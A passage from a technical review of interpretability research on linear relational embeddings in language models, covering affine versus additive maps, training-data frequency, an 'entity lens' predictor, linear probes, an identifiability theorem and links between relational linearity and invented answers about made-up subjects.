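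A translation would fail in this case too. If the middle-layer state of *student* contains little that the output layer can read, the new content has to supply everything that distinguishes *students* from *cars* in the final state. That content differs from noun to noun, while a translation adds the same vector to every noun's state. An affine map could still work, because its matrix can compute new content from the subject.

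Oskin also compared small models, with about 125 million parameters each, that differed only in their random starting values. After he aligned their output vectors, their middle-layer directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. If larger models such as GPT-J, which has about 6 billion parameters, are like this, the difference between a final-layer vector and a middle-layer vector depends partly on the random starting values.

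### Is the offset constant within one layer?

The rotation example assumes that singular and plural differ by the same vector within a layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) provides some support for this. Li and Subramani computed the difference between the mean hidden states of two inflectional categories, such as past tense and *-ing* form, and added this vector to the state of a word like *jumped* at the same layer. In most of the 25 models they tested, a linear classifier then usually classified the state as an *-ing* form.

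The test is lenient because the classifier only has to recognize some *-ing* form, so the result doesn't show that the state moved to *jumping* instead of *walking*. Li and Subramani also scaled the vector up, typically fivefold, which makes it easier to cross the classifier's boundary but gives little evidence about whether the original offset had the right length. The method worked less well in the middle layers of models that compress their hidden states into few dimensions there, although the classifier could still identify the inflection.

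Direct tests of offsets within a layer have had more mixed results. In Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues got analogies between capitals right about as often as the model does when prompted with five examples. But their method did less well on present participles such as *code* → *coding*, which they found odd for such a simple task. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues' zero errors on inflection don't help settle whether offsets work there, since random vectors would also produce zero errors.

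A change of space is therefore enough to explain why translation fails, but nobody has shown that it is the actual cause. Morphological offsets in GPT-J might also vary within a single layer.

### How can a matrix make plurals by itself?

The rotation example does not explain one of Xia and Kalita's results. In the example, b contains the whole difference between singular and plural, so the matrix alone gives As, the singular noun moved to the final layer. If GPT-J worked this way, the linear LRE should output *student* instead of *students*.

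For some relations, something like this does happen. Xia and Kalita checked whether the matrix's top prediction was the correct form or only the stem:

| Relation | Correct form | Stem | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb + *-tion* | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective + *-ness* | 7 | 35 | 6 |

For *-ness*, the matrix mostly returned the stem. This can still count as faithful, because the test checks only the first token. If the model splits a word like *righteousness* into pieces, its first token may be the same as that of *righteous*, so a matrix that merely copies the adjective would pass. High scores on suffixes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a matrix can form words.

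Cases where copying the stem is enough are still useful evidence about the change of space, because a translation would need to do almost nothing if the two layers shared a space. Additive methods fail on morphology anyway, which suggests that the subject's state isn't readable as a word in the final layer.

For plurals, however, all 42 top predictions were correct, including irregular ones such as *children* and *women*, so the matrix must contribute the plural as well as the noun. A matrix can do this if all the subjects have something in common. In the example, both singulars lie on the line where x + y = 1. The matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (2, 1) maps every noun on that line to its correct plural without adding b. This matrix is A plus a second matrix that turns the shared part of the subjects into the plural offset.

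The shared part could be whatever marks a word as a singular noun. For the Jacobian to capture this, GPT-J's output would have to become more plural as that component of the subject's state grows. Subtracting the average subject state from s before multiplying would test this. If the plural comes from the shared part, the result should lose its preference for *students* over *student*. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) compares matrices applied with and without such a subtraction, but only for subjects such as people and countries.

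### Relations where a constant is enough

Adding a vector works better on colors than on plurals. A likely reason is that many things have the same color, while almost every noun has its own plural. A fixed vector that points toward common colors will often give the right answer whatever the subject is.

Xia and Kalita counted the different first tokens among the correct objects of some BATS relations. With 50 pairs per relation, these counts limit how well a model can do by always giving the same first token. In the last column, the lower figure applies if the tokens are spread as evenly as possible across the objects, and the higher one applies if a single token begins as many objects as the count allows.

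| Relation | Distinct first tokens | Possible score of the best constant answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *over-* + adjective | 4 | 26–94 |
| *un-* + adjective | 7 | 16–88 |
| Person and nationality | 13 | 8–76 |
| Animal and shelter | 18 | 6–66 |
| Synonyms of different intensity | 35 | 4–32 |
| Noun plural | 47 | 4–8 |

For plurals, a constant answer can't score above 8%. For *un-*, the model is scored only on the first token of the word, which is often just *un*, so it can be right without identifying the adjective that follows. This would explain why prefixes are an exception among the morphological relations, because the correct first token depends mostly on the relation and hardly at all on the subject. Xia and Kalita suggest that a linear map suits such relations less well because it has to send many subjects to the same token. But a matrix can do that by discarding what distinguishes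 the subjects. It is harder to produce the common answer without b, which again requires the subjects to share something.

The two explanations fit together. If the final layer can't decode the subject's middle-layer state, s in the formula s + b is close to noise and the method behaves much like a constant. Vector length probably adds to this effect. In Oskin's models, hidden states grew about 1.6 times longer between layers 1 and 6 and about 1.7 times between layers 8 and 11, so a vector b on the scale of the final layer would outweigh a subject vector s taken from an early layer.

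The color scores only partly support this. The bias method reached 45% and the affine LRE 70%, so the subject affects the answer for at least some colors. A baseline that always gives the most common answer, like the one Ravfogel and colleagues used, would show how much of the 45% depends on the subject.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that s + b fails on plurals, so repeating that test in more models would not distinguish them. Testing o = Ms + b, where all relations share one conversion matrix M and only b differs between relations, would help. Hernandez and colleagues did not run this test.

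The 2026 paper's matrix from the neutral prompt "… is known for" was meant for this kind of use, but the paper excluded relations between words because the prompt makes no sense for a verb or an adjective. For morphology, M could come from prompts in which the model repeats a word. The average Jacobian over those prompts would describe how a word gets from the middle layer to the output with no relation involved, which is the role of A in the example.

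If translation fails because of the change of space, Ms + b should do almost as well on plurals as an affine map with a matrix specific to plurals. If Ms + b does much worse, the plural relation requires its own matrix, and plural offsets aren't constant in GPT-J even after the conversion.

The number of possible answers needs a separate control. One could score *un-* adjectives on the whole word, so that *unhappy* and *unfair* count as different answers, and choose colored things so that every color is equally common. If s + b succeeds because some answers are common, its scores should fall to about the level of b alone, while the scores of Ms + b should fall less wherever the subject's state contains the answer. Scores on plurals should hardly change, because plurals already have almost as many different first tokens as pairs.

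## What predicts which relations an affine map decodes well?

On OLMo-3-7B, the faithfulness of LREs ranges from 87.5% for countries' capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers, and is even lower for companies' CEOs. Logical form doesn't explain the gap between capitals and fathers, since both relations are nearly one-to-one. The LRE matched the model on 21 of only 24 countries, so the true rate for capitals could be from about 70% to 95%. Even the lower end is far above the rate for fathers, which comes from more than 900 people.

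### Frequency in the training text

In static embeddings, analogies are more accurate for pairs that often occur together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether LREs also depend on frequency. They used two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, because the training text is public and its order can be reconstructed. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object, across about two trillion tokens. They then built LREs at eight points in training, the first after 41 billion tokens. They also tested GPT-J, using counts from whole documents.

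They measured how often edits to the subject's hidden state succeeded. They preferred this score to faithfulness because a model early in training often gives the same answer to every question, and an LRE can easily match that answer.

Edit success correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences of subject and object (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Average edit success was over 90% above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to tell.

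After 41 billion tokens, relations that had passed the threshold already had good LREs. This suggests that exposure to the pairs matters more than how far training has progressed. But passing the threshold isn't required, since some relations below it also had good LREs.

A model can also answer correctly about a relation that its LRE doesn't capture. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations co-occurred 21 times on average. For foods and their countries of origin, edits succeeded 65% of the time at one point in training, when only 42% of the model's answers were right. Merullo and colleagues also found that LREs worked about as well when built from examples the model got wrong.

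They then tried to predict frequency from LREs. A regression trained on OLMo-7B's LRE scores estimated how often an object appears in GPT-J's training text. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used the model's probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in the training text, but the estimate was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

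For eight commonsense relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and edit success was only 0.42. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure of how often text expresses such a relation. For example, a text can explain what historians do without containing the phrase "researching history".

None of this shows that frequency causes good LREs. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text. Frequent relations may also be easier to decode for other reasons. For example, countries and capitals are mentioned often, but there are also few of them.

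Frequency predicts less on OLMo-3-7B. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* compared the faithfulness of 28 relations with counts of documents in the model's training data. The correlations here are between rankings rather than raw values.

| Measure of frequency | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents with the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents with the object | 0.57 |
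| Documents with both | 0.46 |
| Share of the subject's documents that also contain the object | 0.55 |

The two papers disagree about whether co-occurrence or object frequency is the better predictor. Their methods differ in several ways that could explain this, including the score they use and whether they use whole documents or training sequences. Object frequency may also predict faithfulness even if it has little to do with learning individual facts, because relations with few possible objects, such as sports or countries, tend to have frequently mentioned objects.

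Some evidence that frequency matters comes from the test with 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The LRE found the capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 added countries, which are rarer in text. Its errors included answering Paris for both Ivory Coast and Morocco.

### What the subject evokes by itself

The same paper proposes that an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state, before the model reads anything about the relation. It measures this with an entity lens, which estimates what the model is ready to say about an entity. For capitals, the procedure is as follows:

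1. Choose some other countries as references and put each into the neutral prompt "… is known for".
2. Record each reference's hidden state sᵢ at layer 17, about halfway through the model, and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ from there to the output.
3. Record the hidden state s of the country to be tested, and compute the average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the references.
4. Pass the result to the output layer, which ranks every token in the vocabulary.
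5. Find the rank of the model's own answer to the question about the capital.

The score for a relation depends on the median rank over its subjects. The lens is built much like an LRE, but it uses the same prompt for every relation and leaves out the anchor, which is the average output of the reference subjects.

| Relation | Subjects per object | Typical rank of the answer in the lens | Faithfulness (%) |
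|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | 1.3 | 3 | 89 |
| Country and largest city | 1.0 | 6 | 92 |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 7 | 88 |
| Person and sport | 63.6 | 17 | 95 |
| Person and native language | 30.6 | 49 | 92 |
| Landmark and continent | 189.4 | 270 | 92 |
| Person and occupation | 26.5 | 550 | 71 |
| Star and constellation | 11.7 | 3,200 | 47 |
| Person and father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7 |
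| Company and headquarters | 4.1 | 17,000 | 54 |
| Country and currency | 1.3 | 31,000 | 40 |
| Company and CEO | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5 |

Across all 28 relations, the lens score and faithfulness have a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation stays between 0.70 and 0.80 when all relations with any one type of subject, such as people, are left out. Controlling for the number of subjects per object and how common the answer's first token is raises it from 0.74 to 0.78.

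The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because step 5 needs the model's answer, and getting that answer requires a prompt about the relation. Some agreement between the lens and the LRE is also to be expected, because both multiply a middle-layer state by Jacobians of the same model. Still, the correlation shows that much of what makes an LRE work is available without a prompt for the relation.

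In a separate test that used no Jacobians, the model wrote 90 tokens after each of two neutral openings, such as "… is best known for", and the researchers checked whether the correct object appeared. The model named the correct country for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, and the father for 11% of people. The paper compares these rates with the lens. Comparing them with faithfulness instead, using the paper's published figures for 14 relations, gives a rank correlation of about 0.70. The biggest exception is the relation between countries and their largest cities, which has a faithfulness of 92% even though the model named the largest city for only 21% of countries.

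The lens predicted faithfulness less well in six other models. The table compares it with the logit lens, a simpler method that passes the subject's hidden state directly to the output layer.

| Model | Entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
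| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The correlation also depends on the wording of the neutral prompt. With the original prompt, the correlation for Qwen3 8B was 0.34. It rose to 0.66 when the researchers put a line break before the subject, because this model's hidden states are unusually large at the first position. Other wordings gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The researchers tried these variations after seeing the low result, so 0.66 is probably somewhat too high.

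The choice of references can also lower the rank of the correct answer, because subtracting the references removes whatever they share with the subject. For 61 French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when all eight references spoke other languages, but 665 when all eight spoke French. A version without the subtraction, the average of Jᵢs, kept "French" between ranks 55 and 82 for every set of references. Its correlation with faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B was 0.77, about the same as the original's.

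The lens is much worse at predicting which facts within a relation an LRE gets right. The paper compared how highly the lens and the LRE ranked the model's answer for each subject. The median correlation within a relation was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. If prominence in the subject's hidden state were the whole explanation, it should also separate a relation's easy subjects from its hard ones. The paper attributes the low values partly to faults in the data.

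### Few answers and many answers

The number of possible answers explains some of the largest errors in the lens's predictions. Few names evoke a gender, and few landmarks evoke a continent, but LREs do well on both relations because each has so few possible answers. Faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than the lens score predicted for gender, and 24 points higher for continents. Always answering "Antarctica" would be correct for 74% of the landmarks in the dataset, which is why Merullo and colleagues left out the continent relation.

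For the relations linking people to their parents and companies to their CEOs, faithfulness was 26 to 38 points lower than predicted. These relations have hundreds of answers, and nearly every subject has its own.

Yet the number of subjects per object is a weak predictor of faithfulness by itself, with a correlation of 0.36. One reason is that it doesn't reflect how many different objects a relation has in total. In the table, capitals and fathers both have one subject per object, but there are 24 capitals and hundreds of fathers, so an affine map for capitals has to separate only a small set of well-known cities.

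A relation can also score low because it combines several relations. For products and their makers, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* fitted separate affine maps to cars and to software. Compared with one map for all products, these raised the cosine between predicted and actual objects by an average of 0.018 for cars and 0.009 for software. Offsets between wholes and their parts had shown a similar pattern, but the gains here are too small to explain much of the variation between relations.

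### Faults in the measurement

Some differences between relations come from how researchers score them. The first-token problem that inflates the score for universities is even more common among parents' names, because many people share a first name. For mothers, 61% of distinct objects share their first token with another object, and for fathers 58% do. Scores for these two relations are already low, and scoring full names would probably lower them further.

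The problem was more extreme for the years in which US presidents were born and elected. Both relations first had a faithfulness of 100% on OLMo-3-7B. The model splits a year such as 1743 into a space, "174" and "3", so this score showed only that the LRE and the model both predicted a space next. Moving the space into the prompt lowered faithfulness to 74% and 79%. Without this correction to the two relations, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

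A name can also lead the model to represent the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star rho01 Cnc, the lens returned words about machining, since CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. An LRE may fail on such subjects because the model represents the wrong entity, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the relation is linear.

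*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* tried six layers and six values of β for each relation, then chose the best of the 36 combinations using the same subjects on which it reported the score. This makes relations with few subjects look better than relations with many. If all 36 combinations had a true faithfulness of 50% and independent errors, the best would score about 70% on 24 subjects but only about 53% on 900. The actual effect is smaller because real combinations give similar errors. The scores also include the subjects that appeared as examples in the prompt and those used to estimate the map. For capitals, these make up 16 of the 24 countries.

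### Different models, layers and wordings

Faithfulness also depends on the method. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained linear probe often succeeded where an LRE failed. The subjects were whole sentences, and the relations were questions about them, such as what tense a sentence is in.

The researchers asked the model the question and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. They then ran the sentence through the model without the question and trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the model's hidden state. Training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities were from the model's. They trained the probe on 80% of the sentences and tested how well it matched the model's top answer on the rest. The table gives the F-scores for middle layers,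 where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Possible answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which language is it in? | 20 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Which tense is it in? | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is it true? | 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Is it a fact or an opinion? | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The same relation can be close to linear in one model and much less so in another. LREs came close to the probe only for the question about truth. The comparison is less reliable because Valer and colleagues had to use a different prompt for the LREs, and with it the models sometimes favored one answer, such as "Swahili", whatever the sentence was.

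A probe can also succeed for an uninteresting reason. If the model gives the same probabilities for every sentence, a constant matches them perfectly. To detect this, Valer and colleagues calculate a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − H(average probabilities) + average H(probabilities)

H is entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all answers are equally likely. The score is 1 if the probabilities never change and 0 if the model is always certain but uses all the answers equally often. The score was 0.91 for Gemma's judgments of facts and opinions, which makes this relation a poor test of linearity in Gemma.

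Results also depend on the layer. In Llama, the probe predicted language and tense well from early layers, while truth and opinion were easiest to predict from the middle layers. An LRE study that used a single layer for every relation could therefore make some relations look less linear than others when they differ only in where the model encodes them.

Rewording the question usually mattered less. Llama's score fell by about 7 points when the question about a sentence's language was asked in Italian instead of English. For questions about truth, the choice of answer words (True/False, Valid/Invalid or Yes/No) made little difference in Llama. It made more difference in Gemma, mainly in the early layers.

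These results do little to explain why a person's father is so hard to decode, because none of the questions has more than 20 answers. The probe also needs a separate set of weights for each answer, so unlike an affine map between hidden states, it can't produce an answer that never appeared in training.

### A property of the predictions or of the vectors?

Two models can give the same probability to every next token and still use different vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, a relation is linear either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Under those conditions, a model's predictions determine whether an affine map can work for the relation.

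The simplest case has a short proof. Let λ(x) be the final vector that the first model computes for a text x, and λ′(x) the second model's. If both have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, identical predictions imply that a single invertible matrix M connects the two:

λ(x) = Mλ′(x)

Now suppose the relation is affine in the first model. Its vector for the subject followed by the relation, λ(sr), is then an affine function of its vector for the subject alone:

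λ(sr) = Wλ(s) + b

Substituting Mλ′ for λ and multiplying by the inverse of M gives

λ′(sr) = M⁻¹WM λ′(s) + M⁻¹b

This is also an affine map, with a different matrix and vector. If W is the identity, M⁻¹WM is too, so an exact translation remains a translation.

Vectors can have parts that don't affect any prediction, and two models with identical predictions can differ arbitrarily in these parts. The theorem therefore requires the relation to hold in the parts that do affect predictions. The same restriction applies to parallel offsets between unembedding vectors. If the offsets *easy* → *easiest* and *lucky* → *luckiest* are parallel in one model, they are guaranteed to be parallel in another model with identical predictions only within the part of the space that affects those predictions. Researchers often find parallel offsets in the full vectors anyway. Marconato and colleagues suggest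 that the training method or the architecture may favor some of the equivalent models over others.

The theorem applies to LREs only indirectly, because it compares final-layer vectors, while an LRE starts from a middle layer. Two models with identical predictions could compute them in different ways, and an LRE might work in the middle layers of only one. Real models also never have exactly the same predictions, so the theorem is compatible with the differences between Llama and Gemma. It doesn't predict which relations are linear or explain why they are.

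### Invented answers about made-up subjects

If a model can get from subject to object with a simple map, the map may produce an answer even for a subject that doesn't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tests this idea with 200 made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. One question is which country Tedoso Hall is in. The model should say it doesn't know, so any specific answer counts as invented. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the responses, and its labels matched a person's in all 200 cases checked.

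The study measures linearity on real pairs. It fits an affine map to 75% of a relation's pairs, using ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in the matrix. It then tests the map on the remaining pairs:

Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

Here, s comes from a middle layer and o from a late one. Δcos measures how much closer in direction the map's output is to the correct object than the subject was. It was 0.94 for landmarks and their countries, for example, and 0.62 for companies and their CEOs. Across 28 relations, Δcos correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90.

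All four models invented more answers for relations with a higher Δcos. For the last column of the table, Δcos was calculated with a translation instead of an affine map.

| Model | Invented answers (%) | Correlation, affine map | Correlation, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

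A translation predicts invented answers about as well as an affine map does. How well an affine map decodes a relation may therefore depend on how easily a model can reach the right kind of object, rather than on whether it can find the object of a particular subject. Δcos doesn't distinguish between the two, because if a relation's objects lie close together, as countries do, a map that ignores the subject and always returns the average object would also have a high Δcos.

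The number of possible answers is a related problem, because a model can guess a continent more easily than the name of a CEO. The study controlled for this in six ways, and Δcos remained a significant predictor in five of them. The exception was the control for the effective number of objects, which counts rare objects less than common ones. Together with differences between the models, that measure explained 61% of the variation in invented answers. Adding Δcos raised this to 65%, which wasn't a significant improvement (p = 0.09). With only 15 relations, it is hard to separate the effect of linearity from that of the number of possible answers.

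The study also looked at wrong answers about real subjects. About 81% were plausible, such as the wrong country for a landmark, and plausibility was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. But an answer counted as plausible only if it named something that exists. "Salomon Menuhin", given as the name of Yehudi Menuhin's father, was counted as implausible because no such person is publicly known. Models can easily make up a person's name but rarely make up a country, so this rule favors relations with a small, fixed set of answers.

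The paper presents all these findings as correlations. It did not apply the fitted maps to the made-up subjects, or change a hidden state to see whether a model would stop answering. It also could not control for how often each relation appears in the training text.

They suggest that models may need stricter checks before answering questions about highly linear relations. But the prompt had a much larger effect. The figures in the table come from a prompt that asked for a single short phrase. When the prompt told the models to answer only if they knew, the share of invented answers fell to 3.9% for Mistral and to almost zero for the other three.
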